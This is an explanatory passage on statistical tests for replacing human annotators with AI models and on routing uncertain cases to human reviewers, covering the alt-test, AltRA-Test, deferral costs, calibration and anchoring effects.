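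Majority labels can make a model look better than people, as with GPT-5 and the market tweets, but they can also make it look worse. Suppose three raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and a model is exactly as good as they are. Any two raters will agree on 68% of items, while the model will agree with the majority on 74%, so comparing those figures makes the model look better than the raters. But each rater agrees with the majority on 84% of items, because the majority includes that rater's own vote, and comparing the model's 74% with this figure makes the model look worse. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which examines model judges of code summaries and commit messages, reports that pooled labels often make the judges appear to match or surpass people when raters disagree.

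### The alt-test

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test, or alt-test, makes the comparison fair by leaving one rater out at a time. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. With raters A, B and C, the tester sets C aside and compares both C and the model with A and B. If A and B call a clip an interruption, the model wins if it labels the clip an interruption and C does not. If A and B disagree, any answer matches one of them, so the model and C tie. The tester then works out the share of clips on which the model did at least as well as C, and the share on which C did at least as well as the model, so ties count towards both.

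The model's share can be somewhat lower than the rater's, because a model costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues subtract an allowance from the rater's share: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The model beats C if its share exceeds C's reduced share by more than chance would plausibly explain. The tester repeats this with A and then B left out, and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

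Suppose the model does better than C on 15 of 100 clips, does worse on 20 and ties on 65. Counting ties, the model's share is 80% and C's is 85%, which the allowance for a crowdworker lowers to 75%. The model's five-point lead on 100 clips could easily be luck (p is about 0.2), so it does not beat C. The model would need about 380 clips with the same pattern to beat C. If C were an expert, the larger allowance would let the model win on the original 100.

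The test is therefore easiest for a model to pass when the human raters are most skilled. Calderon and colleagues justify this by the cost and scarcity of experts, but they also say that the allowance can reflect how serious mistakes would be, which might justify a smaller allowance in a clinic. In their experiments, almost every model failed with an allowance below 0.05 and almost every model passed with one above 0.3. A team that chose the allowance after seeing its results could therefore make almost any model pass or fail.

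Ties make the test too easy to pass when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose three raters each mark interruptions on 10% of clips, with an alpha of 0.60, and a program always answers "not an interruption". A rater beats the program only on clips that all three raters call interruptions, perhaps 5% of the total. The program beats a rater on clips that only that rater calls interruptions, perhaps 2%. This three-point difference is well inside the allowance, so with 100 clips the program would usually pass without detecting any interruptions. Calderon and colleagues found the same problem in a dataset of summaries, where experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. They suggest giving more weight to items whose majority label is rare.

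### AltRA-Test, step by step

The alt-test also needs each rater to label a good number of shared items, which crowdworkers often don't do. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 raters who judged only ten pairs each, far too few to test the model against any one of them. It instead averaged, over all raters, how often the model did at least as well as the rater left out.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, introduced a test in November 2026 that does not use the raters' identities at all. It works like this:

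1. Draw a random sample from the rated items, as large as the original set. Put each item back after drawing it, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick k of its human ratings at random, normally three. These form the human panel.
3. Copy that panel and swap one rating, chosen at random, for the model's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each panel across all the items, and subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha.
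5. Add a margin for the loss of agreement that the team is willing to accept, c(k_c/k)(1 − human alpha).
6. Repeat the whole process 300 times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

In the formula for the margin, c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the team will accept, and k_c is the panel size for which the team chose c. Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1 for panels of three. The factor k_c/k shrinks the margin for larger panels because replacing one of ten ratings changes alpha less than replacing one of three.

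Suppose k and k_c are both 3, c is 0.1 and the human alpha is 0.40. The margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.06. If the mixed alpha is 0.36, the gap is −0.04 and the adjusted gap is +0.02, so the loss is within the margin. But the model passes only if the 5th percentile of the adjusted gaps is above zero. If those gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 5th percentile is about −0.013 and the model fails. With four times as many items, the standard deviation would roughly halve, the 5th percentile would rise to about +0.004 and the model would pass.

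The mixed alpha makes a weak model look somewhat stronger than it is, because replacing one of three people with the model still leaves one of the three pairs entirely human. If people agree with each other at 0.40 and the mixed alpha is 0.36, the model agrees with people at only about 0.34, assuming it uses each label about as often as they do. At the edge of the margin, the model's agreement with people would be 0.31.

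Because alpha corrects for chance, the program that never reports an interruption fails this test. Swapping it in would lower raw agreement only from about 93% to 91%, but alpha would fall from 0.60 to about 0.27, and the margin would be only 0.04.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated tasks with known right answers. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed, compared with about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models passed. On tasks with only two labels, just 82% of them passed even with 200 items, so a team whose raters choose between "interruption" and "not" should collect more than the 100 items that often suffice for other tasks.

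### How often models pass

The researchers then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Most models cannot handle every format, so this gave 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which asked the model to reason before answering, models passed in 71 pairs (35%). When models could use the best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95 (47%).

The higher figure is probably a slight overestimate. Each extra prompt gives a borderline model another chance to pass by luck, and the prompts appear to have been compared on the same items used to decide whether the model passed. A company could avoid this by choosing its prompt on one set of clips and testing the model on another.

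Results depended heavily on the task. The table shows how many of 11 models, using their best prompts, passed each test on seven text datasets where Omar and colleagues could run both tests.

| What people rated | Human alpha | Passed AltRA-Test | Passed alt-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars given in a restaurant review (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 11 | 11 |
| Severity of abuse aimed at a chatbot | 0.71 | 3 | 4 |
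| Quality of a summary | 0.60 | 2 | 6 |
| Quality of a prompt | 0.37 | 8 | 5 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 9 | 0 |
| Safety of a chatbot conversation (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 4 | 9 |
| Intensity of loneliness (Loneliness) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Models were no more likely to pass when human agreement was high. Human raters agreed very well about loneliness, but replacing a rater with a model using the default prompt lowered alpha from 0.90 to at most 0.61. The models had received the raters' guidelines, so the raters may have shared an understanding that the guidelines did not state. No model passed on Persuasion either, a dataset about how persuasive a text is, where the human alpha was 0.31.

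The two tests often disagreed. Across nine datasets, including two with images or audio, they gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. They would match in about half the cases by chance, so the kappa between them is roughly 0.44, which would worry a team if it came from two raters. Much of the disagreement came from irony and chatbot safety, where the tests differed in opposite directions. Without right answers, nobody can tell which test was correct in these cases. The best reason to prefer AltRA-Test is that it did better in the simulations that compared the two, in which every rater labelled every item. A team should still choose its test before it sees the results.

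Calderon and colleagues' results show that a single verdict can also be too broad. They had models from 2024 rate photographs of skin lesions on five features. All the models passed the test for colour, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In another dataset, experts assessed replies to queer teenagers seeking support, using ten questions. Every model passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on four other questions, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation. The company with the meeting software should likewise test "did someone take the floor?" separately from "was it rude?"

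### When raters belong to groups

AltRA-Test draws its panels from all the raters, so large groups influence the result more than small ones. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different standards. When one group was much larger, a model that followed that group's standard usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller group. A model that followed the smaller group's standard rarely passed, even when it made fewer errors than the human raters.

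Pooling can go wrong even when the groups are the same size, as the two offices in case A show. Suppose each office has ten raters who split eight to two on every clip, and the two majorities always disagree. In each office, the majority hears an interruption on half of the clips. Alpha is then about 0.3 within each office. In the pooled ratings, every clip is split ten to ten and alpha is about zero, so the panel has no agreement beyond chance for the model to preserve, and a model that answered at random would probably pass.

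In the group-wise variant, the team runs the same test separately within each group and can require the model to pass in all of them. Omar and colleagues tried this on DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They defined 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the pooled ratings: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only Gemma, the smallest of them, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and Luna failed in two more groups.

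Omar and colleagues conclude that the pooled test had averaged out a misalignment with one group. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because all these failures were near misses. If the results were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing in each group would fail in at least one of the 13 about three-quarters of the time. They are not fully independent, since each person belongs to an age group, a gender and so on, but a failure in some group would still be unsurprising. A company that got this result should collect more ratings from Latinx people before deciding that the model misjudges what they consider unsafe. It should not ignore the warning and rely on the pooled result.

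Group-wise testing also needs more data than many teams have. Each group must supply at least three ratings for each of about 100 items. Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset has only one woman per dialect, so it could not be used to test a model against women's judgements alone.

### When a model agrees too well

A model can pass either test by giving more conventional answers than any person. Calderon and colleagues prove that the alt-test's ideal model for a labelling task always gives the majority's answer. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt came from models that raised alpha, which they take as a sign that the model was a better choice than one more person from the same pool. That is plausible for stars in a restaurant review. On clips that divide listeners, however, a model could raise alpha by always siding with the majority, and the minority's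 view would gradually disappear from the data.

The equivalence variant of AltRA-Test guards against this. A model passes only if the mixed alpha differs from the human alpha by no more than the margin, in either direction. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a similar "Statistical Turing Test", in which the model replaces each rater in turn. The paper found its model statistically indistinguishable from a person on film ratings (p = 0.004), but could not show this for political fact-checks (p = 0.155). Failure doesn't mean that the model was worse, since it may have been more consistent than the people, or there may have been too little data.

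Showing equivalence takes many more items. Omar and colleagues simulated models that were exactly as accurate as the people, using a slightly wider margin (c = 0.125). Only 7% of them passed with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. Two panels can also have the same alpha while disagreeing about different clips, so a model could pass by siding with the majority on contested clips and making random mistakes on clear ones. Omar and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the spread of a model's answers on each item with the spread of people's.

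For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest adapting the alt-test so that minority views count for more, for instance by giving extra weight to items that a single rater flagged as hateful, or to raters who are more sensitive or from minority groups. Either change could be reasonable for moderation, but the result would then depend heavily on the weights, which someone has to justify.

### What a pass leaves open

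Passing the test means very little when human raters barely agree. The margin grows with human disagreement. At a human alpha of 0.05 it is 0.095, so a mixed panel could agree slightly less than chance and still be within the margin. In one speech-quality dataset, the human alpha was 0.05 and all seven audio models passed with their best prompts. In simulations, a model giving random labels never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. The irony and chatbot safety datasets have a human alpha right at that limit.

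Weak raters can also help a model pass the alt-test. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit careless raters to make a model look good. They ask researchers to describe the raters, report how much they agreed, and use a smaller allowance when agreement is low.

Neither test can reveal errors that people and the model share. If a company's raters were biased against women who interrupt, as Hilton's male listeners were, a model with the same bias would agree with them closely, while a fairer model would agree with them less and might fail. Omar and colleagues could check the test against right answers on one real dataset, which contained photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. That is good evidence that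 the test works for naming objects, but there is no equivalent check for rudeness.

The tests also provide no evidence about people missing from the rater pool. Labels from Bazaid and Zubiaga's young raters cannot show whether a model judges sexism as older Egyptians or Moroccans would. A company with offices in Texas and Mumbai needs raters from both places, because labels from Texas alone would not show whether the model is fit for use in Mumbai.

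Finally, both tests compare the model with one typical rater, whereas companies often want to replace the whole panel. In the earlier example, three raters are each right 80% of the time, and their majority is right about 90% of the time. Replacing all three with a model that only matches one rater would therefore roughly double the error rate, from about 10% to 20%. Running the model three times would help little if it repeated the same mistakes. A team that relies on majority votes should keep some people on the panel or look for evidence that the model is considerably better than a single rater.

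### What to do after a fail

A model can fail the test without being worse than people, so the team should first look at how it failed. In four of Omar and colleagues' default runs, the mixed alpha was at least as high as the human alpha, but the results were too uncertain for a pass. In such cases, the team needs more rated items. If the human alpha is below 0.2, the team should instead return to its guideline and raters to find out whether the raters share any standard that a model could learn.

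When the mixed alpha is clearly too low, changing the prompt may help. On Calderon and colleagues' dataset of summaries, GPT-4o mini beat none of the raters until its prompt included four rated examples. It then beat 77% of them on average, partly because the examples showed it how often people gave each score. Omar and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains. A majority vote over three kinds of prompt produced the most passes, 83 of 201, compared with 75 for a prompt with only the task and its guidelines. Any new prompt needs a test on fresh items, as does any later change to the model or guidelines.

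If the model passes on some questions and fails on others, the team can divide the work between the model and people. The meeting software might label who took the floor while people continue to judge rudeness. If the model fails only for one group of raters, the team can retain raters from that group on the panel and report their judgements separately.

A model that fails the test may still be useful when a company needs only an overall rate. Suppose it flags 14% of 10,000 clips as rude. People also judge a random sample of 500 from the full set and call 10% rude, while the model flags 15% of the same 500. The model's rate is five points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the clips is 9%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, study such corrections when one AI model judges another. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than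 the model it is judging, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The correction also applies only to the overall rate and doesn't show which clips the model got wrong, so a manager still could not use the model's label for any one employee's remark.

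## Choosing which cases go to a person

Even a model that passes a replacement test will misjudge some cases, so designers often let it decide most cases and pass the rest to a person, which is called deferral. They usually defer the cases where the model has low confidence. This works well if the reviewer has knowledge that the model lacks. With a perceiver-dependent measure, though, low confidence can also mean that well-informed people disagree about the case, and one more opinion may not settle it.

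### When a review is worth its cost

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow of IBM worked out the best balance between answering wrongly and declining to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If declining is c times as bad as an error, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c. For example, if declining is one-fifth as bad as an error, c is 0.2, and the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

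Suppose that a wrong label costs the company with the meeting software 10 times as much as a review. If reviewers never make mistakes, the software should send a case to a reviewer whenever the model's chance of error is above 10%, because the model's answer would then cost more on average than a review.

Chow's rule treats the cost of declining as fixed, but reviewers make mistakes too, and more on some cases than on others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study systems that also learn where the person is likely to be wrong. With a charge for each review, the rule becomes:

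defer if (model's chance of error × cost of an error) > cost of a review + (reviewer's chance of error × cost of an error)

For rudeness, an "error" has to mean a departure from the company's chosen standard, such as the view of the people affected. On a hypothetical contested remark, the model would disagree with those people 35% of the time, and a single reviewer would disagree with them 30% of the time. The last two rows of the table are guesses at what a better-placed reviewer or a better rule might achieve.

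| Who decides | Cost of review | Chance of departing from the group's view | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | 35% | 3.5 |
| One reviewer | 1 | 30% | 4.0 |
| Majority of three such reviewers | 3 | 21.6% | 5.2 |
| One reviewer from the affected community | 1 | 10% | 2.0 |
| One reviewer with a clearer rule | 1 | 15% | 2.5 |

The single reviewer is more accurate than the model, but not by enough to pay for the review. To pay for it, the reviewer would have to depart from the group's view less than 25% of the time. Three reviewers are more accurate than one if they make independent mistakes, but they cost too much at these prices. The panel becomes the cheapest of the first three options once an error costs more than about 24 times as much as a review. The company can also write a clearer rule once and use it on every later case, although the rule may change what the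 score measures.

The table assumes that the affected group has a single view. If 60% of the people in the meeting found the remark rude and 40% did not, a model that gives the majority's answer has an expected cost of 4. A reviewer chosen at random from this group would disagree with another random member 48% of the time, for a total expected cost of 5.8. Adding reviewers cannot reduce disagreement below 40%, so the company would do better to report the split or choose whose judgement counts, as with the clip that divided two offices.

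A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of crowdworkers who each labelled 200 photographs in a row. One of them was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. A router that relied on this person's average accuracy would send them too few cases early in the session and too many later. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in companies, accordingly treats human review as part of the system that developers have to evaluate.

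### Training a model to defer

Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the answers a classifier can give. The classifier learns from examples with both the right label and the person's answer, so it can concentrate on cases the person tends to get wrong. The simpler alternative is to train one model for the task and another to predict the person's mistakes, then give each case to the task model or the person, whichever seems more likely to be right.

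The paper compared the two methods on photographs, using a simulated reviewer who made mistakes as often as real crowdworkers did. The paper's method reached a combined model and reviewer accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the simpler method. But it sent about 48% of the photographs to the reviewer, while the simpler method sent only about 21%. The test treated reviews as free. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, the roughly 28 extra reviews per 100 photographs would cost more than twice as much as the 1.2 errors they prevented. The paper's method can take the cost of reviews into account, and a company using it should include that cost.

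Using it for rudeness would be harder. The company would need many past decisions by the reviewers and a "right" label for each training example, so it would have to decide whose view counts before training starts.

### What low confidence can mean

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline a case. Novelty rejection applies when the training data contained little or nothing like the case, and ambiguity rejection applies when the label itself is unclear. A model might give a 60% chance of "interruption" because the conversation's style was absent from its training data, or because it has learned that about 60% of listeners hear such moments as interruptions.

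Some of the Nairobi health messages are cases of the second kind. When one member asked why the others were online but saying nothing, one of Ochieng and colleagues' raters read the question as disappointment and the other read it as curiosity. Another reviewer with the same background could give a third opinion but wouldn't know anything the first two didn't.

The standard test of confidence scores also fails to separate the two. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 90% probability are right 90% of the time, and researchers usually count the majority's label as right. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a predictor can fail this test even if its probabilities exactly match how people would vote. On clips that split listeners 60 to 40, it gives the majority's answer a probability of 60%, but that answer matches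 the majority label every time, so the test rates the predictor as 40 points underconfident.

They confirmed this on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. The perfect predictor had a calibration error of 0.25, higher than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model. A common correction cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the real votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

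Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare a model's probabilities with the full spread of human votes. That seems right for a designer who wants to know how divided people are. A platform that has decided to follow the majority needs to know how likely the model's answer is to match the majority's. Ordinary calibration does address that, but using one number for both purposes causes problems.

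Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate ignorance from disagreement by counting evidence. The method treats a model's prediction as equal to a set number of human labels, then adds any real ones. Suppose a prediction counts as five labels, and the model gives two clips a 60% chance of being labelled "interruption". Nobody has labelled the first clip, while ten people have split six to four in favour of "interruption" on the second. The estimate is 60% for both, so a score based on the estimate alone treats the clips alike. But one more vote for "interruption" would move the first estimate to 67% and the second only to 62.5%, so another label is more useful on the first clip.

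Lail tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a larger set of the same kind of sentence pairs. Sending experts the 10% of items with the highest estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than sending the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as using estimated ignorance. The model was about equally unfamiliar with every item, so the part of the method meant to detect unfamiliar cases made little difference.

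Asking the model to rate its own confidence worked badly. In another of Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of weighted dice and predicted how they would fall. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description let it predict the results almost exactly.

### Estimating whether people would agree

A designer can instead try to predict directly how much people will agree with each other. This may work, since *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with people much less on texts the people disagreed about.

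In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had models predict which of two texts people would prefer. They gave each model five examples of one rater's past choices before it made a prediction, then repeated this with examples from four other raters. They used the averaged prediction as the confidence score, which is low when the five simulated raters disagree.

The team then used 500 human-judged items to decide how confident the model had to be to answer a case. They started with a very strict threshold and loosened it as long as they could be 90% confident that the model would disagree with the human majority on no more than a set share of the cases it answered, such as 10%. For example, if the model disagreed on 12 of 200 answered cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%, so the threshold would be acceptable. With 16 disagreements, the rate could be about 11%,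 and they would stop loosening it.

One system passed a case from a cheap model to a stronger one when the first model's confidence was too low, and gave no answer when even the strongest model's confidence was too low. On a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system answered 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's answer whenever it assigned that answer a probability of at least 90% covered 90% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

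These models are now old, but the way of setting the threshold works with any model. The guarantee concerns only agreement with the majority, so an answer that 40% of raters reject still counts as correct. It also covers the answered cases as a whole, so the system could meet its target while doing badly on one dialect. The other 44% of summaries still need reviewers. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee and corrects for models' biases when comparing two texts, but it too applies only to choices between two options.

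In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) look for cases where values conflict. They gave GPT-5.4 Nano five instructions, each with a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each resulting "agent" decided whether to remove each of 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset and explained why. The researchers then compared the agents' reasons and decisions with how much human raters disagreed about the posts. They counted the agents as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision.

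| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak single out cases in the last row for human review, because agents that notice the same things but decide differently may be weighing values differently. Their method ranked a post from the most contested quarter above a post from the rest 72% of the time, compared with 61% for a single model's stated confidence. When all five agents had the same instructions, the method no longer did better than measuring how much their reasons differed.

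Whether the agents' decisions matched mattered much more than whether their reasons did. The agents disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so sending every disagreement to a person would automate very little. Sending only the 127 posts in the table's last row would catch at most about half of the most contested quarter. The researchers had expected posts with similar reasons and the same decision to be good candidates for automation, yet people disagreed about them a good deal. This result is uncertain because there were only 41 such posts, but it suggests that agents built on one model can all miss the same controversy.

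Lail's advice is nearly the opposite of Wawer and Chudziak's. Lail would escalate items the model has learned too little about and leave out those on which experts genuinely disagree, because Lail wants labels that improve a model's predictions, and another label adds little on an item experts are known to disagree on. Wawer and Chudziak want people to make the value judgements. That is a reasonable aim, but if a case goes to whichever moderator is free, the outcome will depend on who was on shift. Contested cases need a panel, or someone with the authority to change the rule.

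### What routing saves

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied how to divide cases between models and human moderators, using costs from the advertising-technology company Zefr. Their model can answer "yes" or "no", or report that the evidence or the policy's definition is inconclusive. A second, much simpler model uses these answers, the probabilities behind them and the first model's stated confidence to predict whether the answer is right. If the answer seems too unlikely to be right, the case goes to a moderator.

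On a test set of about 900 moderation decisions, 150 of which GPT-4o mini had got wrong, the system sent 148 to moderators. The researchers report a cost of $38, compared with $127 for never reviewing anything and $132 for choosing cases by the best simple confidence score. However, their formula overstates the saving because it counts every caught error twice, first by leaving the error's cost out of the total and then by subtracting that cost again. The published figures imply that about 100 of the 148 reviews caught an error. All 148 reviews plus the 50 or so missed errors would therefore cost about $122, slightly less than no review.

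Review saved so little because the team priced it at about 64% of the cost of an error. By Chow's rule, review is then worth its cost only when the model is more likely than not to be wrong. The calculation also assumes that moderators never make mistakes, and if they got one case in twenty wrong, the saving would disappear. The routing was still useful, because the simple confidence score needed 331 reviews to catch about as many errors, for a corrected cost of about $219. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, as in the meeting example, the same routing would cost 648, compared with 1,500 for no review and about 900 for reviewing everything.

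Knowing why a case is uncertain also helps in choosing where to send it. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing or ambiguous evidence to senior reviewers and using gaps in the definition to update the policy. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar approach to labelling tutoring sessions, in which several models label the same material and experts review the disagreements to improve the guideline. In one version, experts label selected cases and explain their reasons, and a model turns the explanations into rules, so an hour of an expert's time can affect thousands of later labels.

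Some cases may need more computation rather than a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a labelling system for online retail that chooses between a quick model answer, a longer one with reasoning, and a person. The paper treats the person's answer as correct but acknowledges that human labels can be inconsistent on subjective rules.

### Unfamiliar languages and settings

A model's confidence is a poor guide to how well it handles a language. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a small classifier to label the sentiment of tweets in 12 languages and set one confidence threshold for all of them. They then tested it on two languages that were not in its training data. It labelled 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets without review, and those labels were right only 34% and 38% of the time, about as often as random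 guesses among three options. Thresholds based on a few hundred labelled examples from each of the two languages sent at least 95% of their tweets to people.

Large models can fail in the opposite direction. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems on the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. Each system had to identify what the user wanted, and the software acted only if the system gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a request for the time in both English and Swahili, but gave its answer a probability of 98% in English and 52% in Swahili. The model handled 59% of English requests without review, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The answers that passed the threshold were rarely wrong in any language, so the main harm was that speakers of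 some languages would wait for a person more often.

In both cases, the designer needs labelled examples from each language to check how the threshold works in that language. Vangala and Vangala estimate that 100 to 200 per language are enough. This solves the problem of unreliable labels but not unequal service, since their method still deferred 43% of Somali news articles and under 8% of those in Nigerian Pidgin. In the voice-assistant study, translating requests into English nearly closed the gap. Translation suits requests like "what time is it?" but is riskier for measuring rudeness or sentiment, because it can remove slang and tone that a local reader would notice.

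Another way to find likely errors is to change a post's wording and see whether the decision changes. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares a post that mixes languages with a plain English version and sends the case to review if the two lead to different actions. This doesn't rely on the model's confidence, but it will miss a post that the model misunderstands in both versions.

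Deferring cases to a fair reviewer can still make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer of tweets who was equally accurate for African American English and other English. The classifier's rate of false accusations was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African American English. When the system deferred by comparing confidence scores, the gap grew to 45 points. This could happen if the classifier was confidently wrong about African American English but unsure about other tweets, because the reviewer would then mostly correct errors in the other tweets. Designers therefore need to measure errors by group both before and after human review.

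### Stakes and reversibility

Some errors do more harm than others, and Bachar and colleagues' fixed weights don't account for this. If reviewers never make mistakes and an error is twice as bad as having to do a review, the software should send a case to a person when the chance of error is above 50%. If an error is 100 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%. A private reminder that someone talked over a colleague might belong near the 50% threshold, and a note in an appraisal near 1%.

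Very low thresholds require very accurate probabilities. If a model is right only 95% of the time when it gives a probability of 99.5%, a 1% error threshold will let those cases through without review even though 5% of them are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that when the probabilities are wrong, separate thresholds for each label can do better than Chow's single threshold, which is best when the probabilities are right. Separate thresholds also suit cases where one mistake, such as wrongly calling someone rude, is worse than the other.

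If a model also estimates the stakes, one that mistakes a threat for a joke will probably rate the message as low-stakes too, and the case will then meet neither criterion for review. Having people review every case in a fixed category, such as "anything that goes into an appraisal", avoids this problem but gives them many easy cases.

An error also does less harm if it can be reversed. Suppose that wrongly hiding a post does 10 units of harm if it stays hidden but only 2 if its author appeals and gets it restored. If 80% of authors appeal successfully, the average error does 3.6 units of harm, and the platform can let the model decide cases where its chance of error is at most 28%. If only 10% do, the average rises to 9.2 and the limit falls to about 11%. A designer who assumes that people will appeal could automate far too much, particularly where users don't know the procedure or don't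 write the platform's main language well. The harm from some errors, such as missing a warning sign in a patient's call, can't be undone.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Every signal based on uncertainty or disagreement misses errors the model makes confidently. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark about whether companies follow accounting standards, used three models to label 20,000 items. People reviewed items on which the models disagreed, but the benchmark reserved the 11,161 unanimous items for training without review. If all three models misread a rule in the same way, a classifier trained on those labels would learn the mistake, and the reviewers would have no chance to correct it.

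A low error rate can still produce many errors. Suppose the meeting software defers 2,000 of 10,000 clips to reviewers and mislabels 4% of the other 8,000, which makes 320 errors that no reviewer sees. The reviewers' corrections won't reveal these errors, since the deferred clips are a different kind of case from the ones the software labels itself.

The remedy is an audit sample, a random set of cases judged by people who have not seen the model's answer. Seeing it could influence their judgement. A random 400 of the 8,000 clips would contain about 16 of the errors, enough to estimate that the full set has between about 180 and 510. The auditors need to come from the group whose judgement the score is meant to represent. Like the raters in a replacement test, they can't reveal a bias they share with the model.

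## What reviewing a model's answers does to human judgement

Audits hide the model's answer to prevent anchoring, in which a suggestion influences the judgement that follows it. In many human-in-the-loop systems, the model instead labels each item first, and a person then approves or corrects the label. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this workflow changes the labels when a task has several defensible answers.

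In one experiment, 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had written a list of 20 themes for these conversations, such as mistrust of vaccines or wanting to get back to normal. Five people read each excerpt and chose every theme they thought applied. A control group saw only the excerpt. A second group also saw GPT-4's choices under the words "Suggested tags", and a third saw them under "Suggested tags from AI". For a fourth group, the answer form already had GPT-4's choices highlighted.

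The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the raters also chose.

| Raters choosing the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with highlighted answers. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Raters did not work faster with suggestions. They spent 54 seconds on an excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time was probably spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers.

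GPT-4 also appeared to become much more accurate, although its labels had not changed. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had read its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, which made suggestions to a separate group, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The findings about New Yorkers changed too. Unassisted raters found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, making this the rarest personal motive. Raters who had read GPT-4's suggestions found this motive in 19 excerpts, and it tied for second.

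Schroeder and colleagues attribute these shifts to anchoring, but the suggestions may also have reminded raters of themes they had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from text, gives an example of a model catching such an oversight. The model linked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to vegetarianism after human raters had missed the connection.

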